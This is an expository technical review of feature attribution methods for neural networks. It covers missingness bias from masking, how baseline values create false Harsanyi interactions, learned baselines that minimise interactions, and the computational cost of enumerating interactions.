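Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, studied how much the replacement matters in large current networks, using eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. In one example, an image classifier correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but it predicts "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour is still visible.

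They call this systematic shift missingness bias and measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs. If q_c is the share of masked inputs assigned to class c and p_c is the share of complete inputs, the measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

Σ_c q_c · log(q_c / p_c),

which is zero when the shares agree. For example, if a classifier finds tumours in half of the complete scans but in only a tenth of the masked ones, the bias is about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

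Some of this shift is legitimate, because a scan with its tumour hidden gives no reason to predict a tumour. Sridhar and colleagues therefore also tested scans without masking the central patches, where a tumour was most likely, and the predictions still moved towards "healthy".

A shift of this kind produces false interactions even if it doesn't depend on which units are masked. Suppose that an image has three patches and that masking any two or more of them lowers the log-odds of "tumour" by 2. Applying the Harsanyi formula to this penalty alone gives −2 for the empty group, 0 for each patch, 2 for each pair and −4 for all three. Every pair appears to cooperate, although the penalty depends only on how many patches are missing. These false interactions arise because the score drops suddenly when a second patch is masked. If each masked patch lowered the score by the same amount, the values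 of single patches would change but the interactions would not.

Changing the replacement reduced the bias in some cases but not in others. For images, Sridhar and colleagues compared black patches with patches of the average colour. For text, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model, to answer medical questions after replacing words with a placeholder or deleting them. XGBoost, a widely used program that combines decision trees, has a built-in way to handle empty table cells, but leaving the cells empty made the bias worse on two of the three tables.

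Each way of masking text has side effects. Deleting a word shifts the positions of the later words, and language models are sensitive to position. Replacing the word with a placeholder keeps the positions but adds a string that may be rare in ordinary writing. The special mask token appears in the training data of models that learn to fill gaps, but usually with only a small share of the words masked, whereas computing the Harsanyi interaction of a small group of words requires text that is almost completely masked.

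Sridhar and colleagues propose correcting the outputs instead. They leave the classifier unchanged and fit a linear function that turns its raw outputs on masked inputs into predictions that agree with those on the complete inputs. This reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables, often by more than retraining the model did, and a separate correction for each share of masked units worked better still. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP ranked the patches more accurately after the correction. However, the target is awkward because the corrected output should still be "tumour" even if the mask covers the tumour. Sridhar and colleagues also tested only explanations that score single units, so it is unknown whether the correction removes false interactions.

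Some findings hold even when hidden features are replaced in a different way. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, 2024) used interactions to choose which patches of a photograph to reveal first, starting from a fully masked image. With 4% of the patches visible, the classifier was right for 90% of the images, compared with 25% when Shapley values chose the patches. The results were similar when common image corruptions replaced masking. This is good evidence about which method finds better patches, but the individual interactions can change a lot without changing how the methods rank.

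### How much interaction remains after masking

None of these tests measures interactions directly. Ren and colleagues (in a paper from 2023 in its published form) tried to do so with a ratio R. They mask a random set of units in an image and compare the total strength of the interactions before and after:

R = average over images of [ (Σ_S |I′(S)| − Σ_S |I_noise(S)|) / Σ_S |I(S)| ].

I(S) is an interaction in the original image, I′(S) is the same interaction in the masked image, and I_noise(S) is its value in an image of pure random noise. Subtracting the noise term accounts for weak interactions that any input would produce. R increases when interactions remain after masking or when masking creates new ones, so Ren and colleagues take a small R as a sign of a good replacement value.

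They computed R for 20 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and 20 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. The last column of the results shows baseline values they learned by reducing low-order interactions.

| Dataset | Zero | Mean | Blur | Conditional sampling | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.17 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

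None of the fixed replacements is reliable on both datasets. The mean is the best of the four existing methods on digits and the worst on photographs. Conditional sampling is clearly better than the other three on photographs, where a flat or blurred patch stands out most, but worse than plain grey on digits.

The figures deserve less trust than their two decimals suggest. Each image had 64 units and therefore 2^64 groups, too many for their interactions to be added up one by one. The appendix to their preprint gives no procedure for estimating the sums in R. It does describe a greedy search for strong patterns, which starts from a random set of units and adds or removes one unit at a time as long as the effect grows, but they used this search to draw pictures of the patterns. The table also gives no margins of error for its averages over 20 images.

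The preprint also does not say which baseline values Ren and colleagues used to measure an image's interactions after masking it. A unit that already has its baseline value has no interactions. If they had used the same baseline values for masking and measuring, only the interactions among the visible units would have remained, unchanged, and R could not have exceeded 1. R was 1.17 for zero baselines, which implies that they measured against a different reference, unless their estimates of the sums were far off. If that reference was the learned baseline, the comparison favoured the learned baseline from the start.

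### Realistic inputs or few interactions

Researchers disagree about what a good replacement should achieve. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) sorts the ways of scoring a set of units into two broad groups, on-manifold and off-manifold. The manifold is the region of possible inputs where real data lie. On-manifold methods fill gaps so that the input stays in that region, while off-manifold methods accept inputs outside it, such as photographs with black squares.

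One argument for realistic inputs is that a network learns from real data, and nothing in its training fixes how it should respond to a half-black scan. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* argues that explanations computed from unrealistic inputs are often incorrect and can hide a model's dependence on sensitive information. In the example of the two identical columns, column 2 could be an applicant's gender and column 1 another entry that reveals it. A zero baseline would then give gender no credit, which a lender could present as evidence of fairness. Conditional sampling would give gender half of the effect. Someone studying discrimination would find this result a useful warning, even though it counts as a false interaction for someone studying the network's computation.

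Sridhar and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a developer can also deliberately hide a model's use of race or gender from LIME and SHAP. The model discriminates on real applications but not on the unrealistic inputs that these methods create.

Ren and colleagues propose judging a baseline by the interactions it leaves, rather than by whether it looks reasonable to a person. If a unit is truly absent, its old effects should be gone and no new ones should have appeared. Networks differ in what they respond to, so a strange-looking patch may have no effect on one of them, while a realistic filling can add evidence of its own. For instance, if a generative model fills a gap in a brain scan with healthy tissue, the filling is evidence for "healthy". In support, they report that interactions in a white-noise image had an average strength of 0.23, compared with 5.53 in a normal image, so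 an input that looks nothing like a real photograph doesn't necessarily create strong interactions.

One objection is that their main comparison is circular, because they trained the learned baselines to weaken low-order interactions and then tested them with R, a metric that gives weaker interactions a better score. R counts interactions of every order, so the test does not exactly match the training, but a good score was still to be expected. R would also fall if a replacement made the network stop responding to the visible patches, which would destroy interactions that should survive masking. Functions with known values of d_j allow a fairer test, since the right answer does not depend on R.

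Even for a known function, the choice of the right baseline sometimes rests on a preference for short explanations. Ren and colleagues discuss a function that contains 1.5 x_3 (x_4 − 1). Written this way, it has one pattern, which becomes zero when x_4 is set to a baseline of 1. The same expression equals 1.5 x_3 x_4 − 1.5 x_3, which has two patterns and suggests a baseline of 0. They choose the first version by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler explanation. That is a reasonable way to choose between descriptions, but both give the same values, so no experiment on the function's outputs could show which is true.

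The evidence so far does not settle the dispute. Conditional sampling does better on photographs, which suggests that realism helps, but its result on digits suggests that realism is not enough. For the narrower task of finding which units a network combines, there is a stronger case for judging a baseline by its interactions, because conditional sampling can create a joint effect in a network that has none. Filling in realistic values is the better choice for finding out what a network's decisions reveal about a person.

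An analyst who is unsure which baseline to use can repeat the calculation with several. In the product function, the interaction of the full group S is non-zero for every baseline that differs from the actual values, while each false interaction disappears when at least one unit missing from it has the correct baseline. An interaction that vanishes or changes sign under a modest change of baseline is therefore suspect.

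Sometimes no single set of baseline values removes all false interactions. Ren and colleagues give the example of a function containing the products (a − 0.5)(b − 3)(c + 2) and (a + 0.5)(d − 3)(e + 2). Setting a to a baseline of 0.5 makes the first product zero but leaves a factor of 1 in the second, which creates a false interaction between d and e even if their baselines are correct. A baseline of −0.5 makes the second product zero but creates a false interaction between b and c, and any other value creates both false interactions. Ren and colleagues saw a similar problem in a network trained on credit data, where the learned baselines of a few inputs depended on the starting values.

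## Learning baseline values that leave few interactions

Wrong baseline values make one pattern in a network look like many interactions. Ren, Zhou and colleagues turn this around: they search for the baseline values that leave the fewest interactions, and take those values to represent absence. The ideal choice is

b* = the b that minimises Σ_x |Ω(x)|, with Ω(x) = { S ⊆ N : |I(S | x, b)| > τ }.

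Here b is the list of baseline values b_1, …, b_n, x runs over the inputs in a dataset, and I(S | x, b) is the Harsanyi interaction of S in the input x. An interaction is salient if its absolute value exceeds the threshold τ, and |Ω(x)| is the number of salient interactions in x. All inputs share the same baselines, so in a table each column has one baseline value. For photographs of a fixed size, the baseline values form an image, and the analyst replaces each masked region of a photograph with the same region of that image.

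Ren, Zhou and colleagues base the objective on Occam's razor. They expect that, among descriptions that reproduce the same scores, the one with the fewest interactions is closest to what the network computes.

Minimising this count directly is impractical. Counting the salient interactions of one input requires computing all 2^n scores, and changing a single baseline changes up to half of them. For a table with 12 columns and 1,000 rows, each trial set of baselines would take about four million runs of the network. A small change in a baseline also usually leaves the number of interactions above τ unchanged, so the count has no useful slope for gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the baselines in the direction that lowers the objective.

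### A baseline that removes everything

For a single input, the objective has a useless solution in which every baseline equals the input. Masking then changes nothing, so every interaction is zero except that of the empty group.

The function from the previous section, f = w(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3), shows this at the input (3, 4). With baselines of 3 and 4, which equal the input values, all four masked samples score w. The interactions of p alone and q alone are each w − w = 0, and the interaction of the pair is w − w − w + w = 0, so only I(∅) = w is left. The correct baselines, 2 and 3, also leave one interaction, which belongs to the pair. The two choices therefore tie if the analyst counts the empty group. If she doesn't, the useless baselines of 3 and 4 leave fewer interactions. In a network with several real patterns, useless baselines like these leave fewer whether or not she counts it.

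Sharing the baselines across inputs makes this harder, because one set of values cannot equal two different inputs. Suppose that the dataset also contains the input (4, 5), and that w is positive. With baselines of 3 and 4, the scores for this second input are w with both units masked, 2w with either one restored and 4w with both. Each unit and the pair then have an interaction of w. The correct baselines give 4w for the pair and nothing else. Leaving out the empty group, the totals over both inputs are:

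| Quantity to minimise | Baselines 2 and 3 | Baselines 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of interactions | 2 | 3 |
| Total size of all interactions | 5w | 3w |
| Total size of single-unit interactions | 0 | 2w |

Minimising the number of interactions now gives the correct baselines. Minimising their total size is easier because it changes smoothly, but it still gives the wrong baselines. (If the empty group is included, the total size is 5w for both sets of baselines.) Minimising the size of the single-unit interactions alone gives the correct baselines, and this size also changes smoothly.

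### Penalising small groups

Ren, Zhou and colleagues therefore replace the count with the total size of the interactions in groups of up to k units:

L(b) = Σ_x Σ_{|S| ≤ k} |I(S | x, b)|.

The sum covers only small groups because a wrong baseline splits a pattern into subsets of its units. If all five baselines in a five-unit pattern are wrong, 26 of the 32 resulting groups, including the empty one, have three units or fewer. Summing over all groups would also penalize the true pattern, which should be kept.

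This sum is still too expensive for an image, so they don't compute interactions at all. They use the change in score when unit i joins a set S of other units, which contains the interactions they want to reduce:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = Σ_{L ⊆ S} I(L ∪ {i}).

If S has m units, the change contains only interactions of up to m + 1 units. Changes in small contexts therefore involve only small groups. Let φ_i^(m) be the average change over all contexts S of exactly m units. (The ordinary Shapley value is the average of φ_i^(m) over all m from 0 to n − 1.) The two losses penalise these changes for context sizes up to a limit λ:

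L_Shapley(b) = Σ_x Σ_i Σ_{m ≤ λ} |φ_i^(m)|,

L_marginal(b) = Σ_x Σ_i Σ_{m ≤ λ} average over S with |S| = m of |v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)|.

L_Shapley takes the absolute value after averaging a unit's effects over contexts of the same size, while L_marginal takes it before averaging. Suppose a unit raises the score by 1 in half of the contexts of some size and lowers it by 1 in the other half. These changes average to zero, so they add nothing to L_Shapley, but they add 1 to L_marginal.

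Training changes only the baselines, not the network's weights. At each step, the analyst can draw some inputs, units and contexts at random, run the network with and without the unit, and adjust the baselines slightly to lower the loss. Each comparison takes two runs, however many groups there are. Even below the limit, large groups have less influence. With ten units and contexts of five, a particular partner of unit i is in the context 56% of the time, but three particular partners are in it together only 12% of the time.

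Both losses penalize the real effect of a unit that acts alone just as they penalize a false interaction. If the network adds w_i x_i to the score, the penalty on that unit is proportional to Σ_x |x_i − b_i|, which is smallest when b_i is the median of the column. When most rows share a value, the learned baseline is that value, so the unit gets no credit in those rows.

### How the limit and the starting point affect the result

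The limit λ needs care. Consider a score that is 1 if columns p and q both contain a 1, and 0 otherwise. Each column contains a 1 in 70% of the rows, independently of the other. The correct baseline is 0, because a 0 in either column switches the pattern off. If both columns have the same baseline b, between 0 and 1, the average distance between a column's value and its baseline is 0.7(1 − b) + 0.3b. With only two units there is one context of each size for each unit, so the two losses coincide. Averaged over the rows, they are:

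| Baseline b | Changes with the other column masked | Changes with the other column kept | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| 0.7 (the mean) | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 1.02 |

If the loss includes only changes with the other column masked, gradient descent from the mean reaches 0, the correct baseline. If it includes both context sizes, the loss peaks near 0.5, and gradient descent from the mean ends at 1, a local minimum and the wrong baseline. When a column contains a 1 in more than about 71% of rows, 1 has a lower loss than 0. This is a milder form of the useless solution, with a baseline equal to most inputs instead of one.

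A small λ avoids this but can leave other errors uncorrected. If only one baseline in a five-unit pattern is wrong, the single false group has four units and appears only in contexts of at least three units. With λ = 2, the loss for that pattern is zero, so training doesn't correct the wrong baseline. Ren, Zhou and colleagues set λ to half the number of units for tables and test functions and to a fifth for images. These are rules of thumb, and the right limit depends on the size of the network's patterns, which the analyst doesn't know in advance.

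They checked for local minima by learning the baselines from two starting points, zero and the mean. On real data, the two runs reached similar baselines for all but a few inputs. This suggests that the choice between these starting points matters little, but both runs could still reach the same poor local minimum. The two starting points are also identical for any column standardised to a mean of zero.

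### Minimising total size near the mean

Ren, Li and colleagues use a different loss in the published 2023 version of their paper on sparse concepts. They start from the task of explaining a network's scores with a small number of interactions, which leads to a sum of two terms:

Σ_S [ v(S) − predicted v(S) ]² + λ Σ_S |I(S)|.

The first term is the error of the explanation on the masked samples, and λ here is the weight of the second term, not a limit on context size. Penalising total size instead of a count is a common statistical method called the lasso, which tends to push small coefficients to exactly zero. Ren, Li and colleagues prove an identity in their supplement that makes the first term zero for any baselines, as long as the explanation keeps every interaction. Learning the baselines therefore affects only the total size. They call this the safest way to lower the loss, since it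 cannot make the explanation less accurate.

The lasso's usual tendency to leave few nonzero terms is not guaranteed here, because changing a baseline changes all the interactions together. The interactions always add up to v(N), so their total size cannot fall below |v(N)|, and it equals |v(N)| whenever no two have opposite signs. For example, if the score is the product of five inputs that are all 1, the total size is 1 with the correct baselines of 0, and also with baselines of 0.5, which split the score into 32 equal parts. The totals differ only for other inputs, such as when one of the five is 0. The score is then 0, and the correct baselines leave no interactions, while baselines of 0.5 leave 32 that cancel but still have a total size of 1. Minimizing the loss therefore reduces cancellation, which often, but not always, means fewer interactions.

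To keep the baselines plausible, Ren, Li and colleagues start each one at the mean of its column and require

(r_i − mean_i)² ≤ 0.01 · variance_i,

where r_i is the learned baseline. It can therefore move by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. This rules out copying an input, unless that input is already very close to the mean. It also rules out the correct baseline in many cases. In the example with two columns, the standard deviation is 0.46, so the learned value must lie between about 0.65 and 0.75, far from 0. The method can adjust a mean baseline but cannot repair a bad one.

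They tested it on a five-layer network trained to detect commercials in television news, using 20 randomly chosen inputs. For each input, they divided the size of every interaction by that of the largest one and plotted the distribution. The learned baselines usually left fewer strong interactions than the mean did, which supports the limited claim that the method makes explanations shorter. It is also a little worrying that shifting the baselines by at most a tenth of a standard deviation visibly changed which interactions looked strong.

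Unlike the method with context sizes, this one still computes every interaction, so it suits only inputs with few units.

### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the true baselines of a network trained on real data. Ren, Zhou and colleagues therefore generated 100 functions from sums, products, powers and the sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Every input and every true baseline was either 0 or 1. They counted a learned baseline as correct if it was less than 0.5 from the true one.

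They repeated the test on functions from Tsang and colleagues' earlier work on detecting interactions. These functions have 92 inputs in total, and the baselines for 61 of them can be worked out from the formulas.

| Functions and loss | Start at 0 | Start at 0.5 | Start at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, L_Shapley | 98.06% | 98.70% | 98.70% |
| Generated, L_marginal | 98.06% | 98.14% | 98.14% |
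| Tsang and colleagues, L_Shapley | 88.52% | 91.80% | 90.16% |
| Tsang and colleagues, L_marginal | 86.89% | 91.80% | 90.16% |

On the second set, these percentages correspond to 53 to 56 correct baselines out of 61. Ren, Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to a few functions that have no strong interactions, so the loss provides little signal for learning their baselines.

The figures are less impressive for runs that start at 0. In the three generated functions printed in the paper, 21 of the 26 correct baselines are 0, so always guessing 0 would be right 81% of the time. Runs that start at 1 are a better test, because most baselines then have to move to the other end of the range. Their accuracy of about 98% is good evidence that gradient descent works on functions of this kind. It is weaker evidence for the limit on context size. Most of the true groups in the printed functions are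 small enough to fall under the penalty, so the variety of inputs must account for much of the accuracy.

One of the printed answers seems to contradict the method's own principle. A function contains the term

sigmoid(−5 x_4 x_5 x_6 x_7 + 2.5),

which is about 0.08 if all four inputs are 1 and 0.92 otherwise. With baselines of 0, the term has one non-empty interaction when all four inputs are 1, and none in any other case. The printed answer is a baseline of 1 for all four. With those baselines, an input containing four zeros has 15 non-empty interactions, all of the same size. A method that minimises interactions should arrive at 0 and lose marks for it. Given the high overall accuracy, such cases were probably rare among the 100 functions, or the printed answer is a mistake.

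A second test measured Shapley values. The functions were sums of products that included some subtractions, so that the correct baselines were not all zero. Ren, Zhou and colleagues derived the correct Shapley values by dividing each term equally among its inputs, and accepted an estimate if it was within 0.01 of the correct value.

| Baseline values | Correct Shapley values |
|---|---|
| Learned | 100% |
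| Zero | 82.88% |
| Setting used in SHAP | 81.25% |
| Mean | 72.63% |
| Conditional sampling | 66.00% |
| Kernel SHAP, an estimation method | 33.88% |

The perfect score is hard to explain from the losses. One of the functions contains the term 1.15(x_5 − 0.91), with x_5 = 1. The correct Shapley value of x_5 is supposed to be 1.15 × 0.09, or about 0.10, which requires a baseline of 0.91. But the term is just 1.15 x_5 minus a constant, and the two losses measure only changes in score, which a constant doesn't affect. If x_5 is 1 in half of the rows and 0 in the rest, as the values printed for the mean baseline imply, its average distance from the baseline is 0.5 for every baseline from 0 to 1. The value 0.91 comes from the way someone wrote the formula, and masking can't reveal it because nothing in the losses singles it out.

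The same function also contains the term −1.98 x_6 (x_4 − 0.94). When x_4 is 0.94, changing x_6 has no effect, so 0.94 is a baseline that removes a joint effect, which is what the method looks for. A learned baseline can be better than zero or the mean for products like this one, and experiments on the function can confirm it. For units that act alone, a "correct" baseline is little more than a choice of reference point.

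### Census records, digits and photographs

Ren, Zhou and colleagues then learned baselines for networks trained on two tabular datasets, German credit records and US census records, and two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. For L_Shapley, they used the log-odds of the correct class as the score. For L_marginal, they replaced the change in score with the total change in the values of the network's second-to-last layer, which made learning faster. This version of L_marginal penalises changes in that layer even if they cancel out before the output, so its baselines may suit the output less well.

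On the census data, where the network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the learned baselines gave occupation more influence than marital status. Ren, Zhou and colleagues consider this roughly consistent with everyday experience. That is a weak argument for the baselines, because the explanation should describe the network, and a network can rely heavily on marital status if it correlates with income in the data.

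The other example is more convincing. One person had no capital gains, but SAGE, a method that samples replacement values from other records, gave the zero in that column a large positive Shapley value for earning over $50,000, even though a lack of capital gains is a strange reason to predict a high income. The learned baselines avoided this result. But most people in such data have no capital gains, and if the column acts mainly on its own, minimizing the losses will put the baseline near zero simply because zero is the median. The column then gets a Shapley value near zero for a person with no capital gains, whether or not the learning has removed any false interaction.

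On digits and photographs, the learned baselines produced attribution maps with less background noise than zero, mean or blurred baselines did. Ren, Zhou and colleagues also judged the maps smoother than those from SAGE and more informative than those from SHAP. The same caution applies to the digits, because if a corner is black in nearly every image, its learned baseline will be close to black and masking it will change very little.

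Another test on MNIST used a decision tree built from ANDs and ORs, because the tree's structure determines the correct Shapley values. The learned baselines gave Shapley values closer to the correct ones than the alternatives did.

None of these results shows that the baselines learned for a real network are correct. The correct baselines were known only in the tests on short formulas, where a few patterns switch on and off cleanly. The tests on real networks relied on how the attributions looked or on the ratio R, which is close to the training objective. A more direct test would train a network on data with a planted pattern, confirm that the network responds to it, and check whether the learned baselines recover the values that switch the pattern off.

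### Baselines for words and for hidden image features

Gradient descent adjusts a baseline in small steps, which is possible for a pixel or an income but not for a word. But a language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, so an analyst can learn a baseline embedding and substitute it for those of masked tokens. The losses stay the same, and the score is now based on the probability of a class or of a stored answer.

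For text, one baseline embedding shared by all positions is more natural than a separate one for each, because the third word of a sentence, unlike the third column of a table, doesn't always mean the same thing. Sharing also makes it harder for the baseline to copy the input, since the same embedding would have to match every word in every sentence.

Some language models already have a similar learned vector, the embedding of the [MASK] token. Gradient descent also produced this embedding, but the objective was to predict missing words, not to leave few interactions. The embedding marks the position as containing a word, which the model may then predict from its neighbours. A baseline learned from interactions could remove more of a word's influence, but it need not resemble the embedding of any token, so the model's response to it could be arbitrary.

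For images, the analyst can replace the values at some positions in one of the network's early layers instead of painting over pixels, which avoids the sharp black edges of a painted square. Each position in such a layer holds a list of numbers that describes a small region of the image. But neighbouring positions usually describe overlapping regions, so they retain some information about a masked region. The interactions are then between hidden features, which correspond only approximately to patches of the photograph.

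Gradient descent on baselines normally needs access to the network's internals, but the output correction that Sridhar and colleagues propose needs only the model's raw outputs. This makes the correction easier to apply to a model that someone else runs.

### Does a unit have an absence value?

Ren, Zhou and colleagues define the true state of absence as the one that triggers the fewest interactions. This stipulated definition may conflict with what people mean by absence. Suppose that a network gives a positive diagnosis if a patient has either of two symptoms, and that each symptom occurs independently in half of the patients. With "no symptom" as the baseline, a patient with both symptoms has three non-empty interactions and a patient with one symptom has one, so the average is 1.25 per patient. With "symptom present" as the baseline, only patients with neither symptom have a non-empty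 interaction, and the average is 0.25. The definition therefore favors the second baseline, which uses the presence of a symptom to represent its absence.

The two explanations describe the same function, since "positive if either symptom is present" and "negative only if both are missing" are logically equivalent. The second needs just one AND, so it is preferable if the aim is a compact description of the function. But a doctor who asks what a patient's symptoms contributed still needs the first baseline, because the simpler explanation makes a different comparison.

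Taufiq, Bloebaum and Minorics (2023) raise a different objection in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. They argue that off-manifold methods, which evaluate a model on unrealistic inputs, make explanations sensitive to how the model behaves outside the data, where its behaviour may have no practical importance. This criticism applies to learned baselines as much as to zeros or means. Penalising changes in small contexts adds to the problem because it chooses baselines by how the network responds to inputs with most units masked, which are usually the least realistic.

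Taufiq and colleagues also criticize on-manifold methods as too dependent on the data distribution and therefore misleading. This criticism partly applies to learned baselines too. In the two-column example, the baseline with the lowest loss changes from 0 to 1 as the share of ones rises past 71%, even though the function stays the same.

Ren, Li and colleagues call the definition of optimal baseline values an open problem. When a unit takes part in two patterns that need different baselines, the value that represents its absence depends on the pattern, so a method that allows one value per unit can only give a compromise.

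Learned baselines are still useful as one more set of values when comparing interactions across several baselines. A group that is strong only with the mean is likely an artefact of that baseline. If a group is strong only with the learned values, the fact that they leave few interactions is no reason to trust it more, because baselines that resemble most of the data can also shorten the list.

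## How the number of candidate groups grows, and what a cap on group size saves

An analyst who wants every Harsanyi interaction of an input has to run the network on all the masked samples, turn the scores into interactions and store the results. Each additional unit roughly doubles all three costs. They start from very different levels, though, because running a network takes far longer than subtracting two numbers. The following figures assume 10 milliseconds per run and eight bytes per stored number:

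| Units | Masked samples | Time for the runs | Subtractions | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 seconds | 5,120 | 8 kilobytes |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 2.9 hours | 10.5 million | 8 megabytes |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 124 days | 16 billion | 8.6 gigabytes |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | about 350 years | 22 trillion | 8.8 terabytes |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^20 years | 6 × 10^31 | 10^31 bytes |

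At a billion subtractions per second, the arithmetic takes 16 seconds for 30 units and about six hours for 40, so running the model takes most of the time. Since 2^10 is about 1,000, a thousand machines let the analyst add only ten more units in the same time. A run time of 10 milliseconds is also optimistic for a large language model with a long prompt. At one second per run, 20 units take 12 days.

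### From scores to interactions

The definition of I(S) combines the scores of all 2^|S| subsets of S. Applying it to each group separately involves 3^n terms in total, or about 3.5 billion for 20 units. The fast Möbius transform computes the same interactions with n · 2^(n−1) subtractions, over 300 times fewer for 20 units, because it reuses intermediate results across groups.

The analyst lists the score v(S) of every set S. She then makes one pass through the list for each unit. In the pass for unit i, she subtracts from the entry of each set containing i the current entry of the same set without i. Half of the sets contain i, so each pass takes 2^(n−1) subtractions. After the last pass, the entry for S is I(S). The results overwrite the scores, so the list never grows.

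In the glove game, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3} start with a score of 1 and all other sets with 0. Only the entry for {1, 2, 3} ever changes. The pass for player 1 subtracts the entry for {2, 3}, which leaves 0. The pass for player 2 subtracts the entry for {1, 3}, which leaves −1. The pass for player 3 subtracts the entry for {1, 2}, which is 0, so the result stays at −1. The final entries for {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3} are 1, 1 and −1, which match the interactions found earlier from the definition.

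The method works because each pass replaces scores with changes in score. After the last pass, the entry for S is the sum of the scores v(T) over all subsets T of S, with the sign of each score flipped once for every member of S that is not in T. These are the alternating signs in the definition.

Adding and subtracting so many scores also magnifies any noise in them. Ren, Gao and colleagues point out that if each score has an independent random error, the variance of the error in I(S) is about 2^|S| times larger. For a group of ten units, the typical error is therefore 32 times that of a single score, so noise of 0.01 in the log-odds becomes 0.32. For a group of 20, it becomes about 10. Such noise can come from low-precision arithmetic or randomly sampled baseline values.

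### Why an exact method needs every run

Suppose a method skips the masked sample for one set R. Two networks could differ only in their scores on this sample. The method would return the same answer for both, even though the interaction of every group containing R differs between them. The interaction of all n units uses every score with a weight of 1 or −1, so computing even this one number requires 2^n runs. The same is true of the Shapley value of a single unit, which also gives every score a non-zero weight.

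Random sampling doesn't solve the problem, because a score could be 1 for a single set and 0 for all the others. With 30 units, a million random runs would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including that set. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note in *ProxySPEX* that the task is exponentially hard without further assumptions. A trained network is unlikely to produce such scores, but the example shows that any faster method must rely on some regularity in them.

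Measuring the interaction within one small group takes few runs of the network, however long the input is. A group of three particular words, for example, takes eight runs. The difficulty is that the analyst doesn't know which three words to test.

Access to the network's weights does not help in general either. Neurons can compute logical operations. If a and b are 0 or 1, then max(0, a + b − 1) is a AND b, and 1 − a is NOT a. A small network can therefore compute any logical formula, with each unit's presence as one of the variables. If no combination of values makes the formula true, all scores are zero and so are all interactions. If some combination does, at least one interaction is non-zero, because the interactions add up to the scores. A fast method for deciding whether a network has any interaction would therefore also be a fast method for deciding whether a logical formula can be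 true, which is an NP-complete problem with no known method that is fast in every case.

Some types of model are much easier. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) gives an exact algorithm for ensembles of decision trees. A leaf of a tree adds its value c to the score only if the masked sample keeps certain units and masks certain others. With a_i equal to 1 for kept units and 0 for masked ones, the leaf's contribution is

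c · Π_{i∈R} a_i · Π_{i∈L} (1 − a_i),

where R holds the units that must be present and L those that must be absent. Multiplying this out gives the leaf's interactions directly, without running the model on masked samples. The time for one group grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the trees, and a group whose members never occur together on a path from the root to a leaf has an interaction of zero.

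Some graph neural networks, which process connected points such as the atoms in a molecule, are easier to analyse for a similar reason. If the score is a sum of parts and each part depends on only a few neighbouring points, the analyst can treat each part separately. If there are 100 parts and each depends on eight points, 100 × 2^8 = 25,600 evaluations of parts are enough. Ordinary image and language networks can't be divided this way, because any patch or word can affect any other.

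Finding the best group can be hard even after the analyst has computed all the interactions. Sumiyasu looks for the k patches of a photograph that make a classifier most confident when the rest are masked, and notes that this problem is NP-hard in general. It is still hard even if no interaction involves more than two units. Suppose each unit is a person, and each pair has an interaction of 1 if they are friends and 0 otherwise. A group of k people reaches the highest possible score only if they are all friends with one another, and deciding whether such a group exists is the clique problem, which is NP-complete.

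Sumiyasu therefore uses a greedy search, which reveals the best patch, then the patch that raises the score most when added to it, and so on. For 196 patches, the complete order takes at most 19,306 runs, and the first eight patches, about 4% of the image, take 1,540. The search also accounts for redundancy. In one of the paper's tests, an image shows four handwritten digits, and the correct answer is the sum of the different digits, with repeats counted once. If three of the digits are 3, 3 and 1, their Shapley values within this group are 1.5, 1.5 and 1, so revealing the two highest-ranked digits shows both 3s, for a sum of 3. A greedy search picks a 3 and then the 1, for a sum of 4. However, the search returns an order of patches, not a list of interactions, and if two patches matter only together, revealing either one first has no effect.

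### What learned baselines add to the cost

Learning baselines multiplies the number of runs, because each gradient step changes the baselines and so invalidates every score except that of the complete input. With ten units, 20 inputs and 500 steps, learning baselines by minimising the total size of all interactions takes about ten million runs, or 28 hours at 10 milliseconds each, not counting gradient computation. With 20 units, it takes more than three years.

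The losses of Ren, Zhou and colleagues avoid most of this because they compare two masked samples at a time. With 100 comparisons per step, 500 steps take 100,000 runs, or about 17 minutes, for any number of units, though longer inputs may need more comparisons for a reliable gradient. This makes learning the baselines feasible, but listing every interaction with them still takes 2^n runs per input.

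### Making n small

Researchers usually limit the number of groups by choosing few units. Ren, Gao and colleagues gave three language models texts of at least 30 words from SQuAD, a collection of encyclopedia passages with questions, and had them predict the next word. They treated only ten words of each text as units and never masked the rest, so each text had 1,024 groups. Even so, 1,000 texts took about a million runs for each model, and they write that testing all the texts in the collection, more than 20,000, would have taken too much computation.

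The words that always stay in place still influence the result. If B is the set of these background words, the interaction that the analyst measures for a group S is

I′(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ B} I(S ∪ T).

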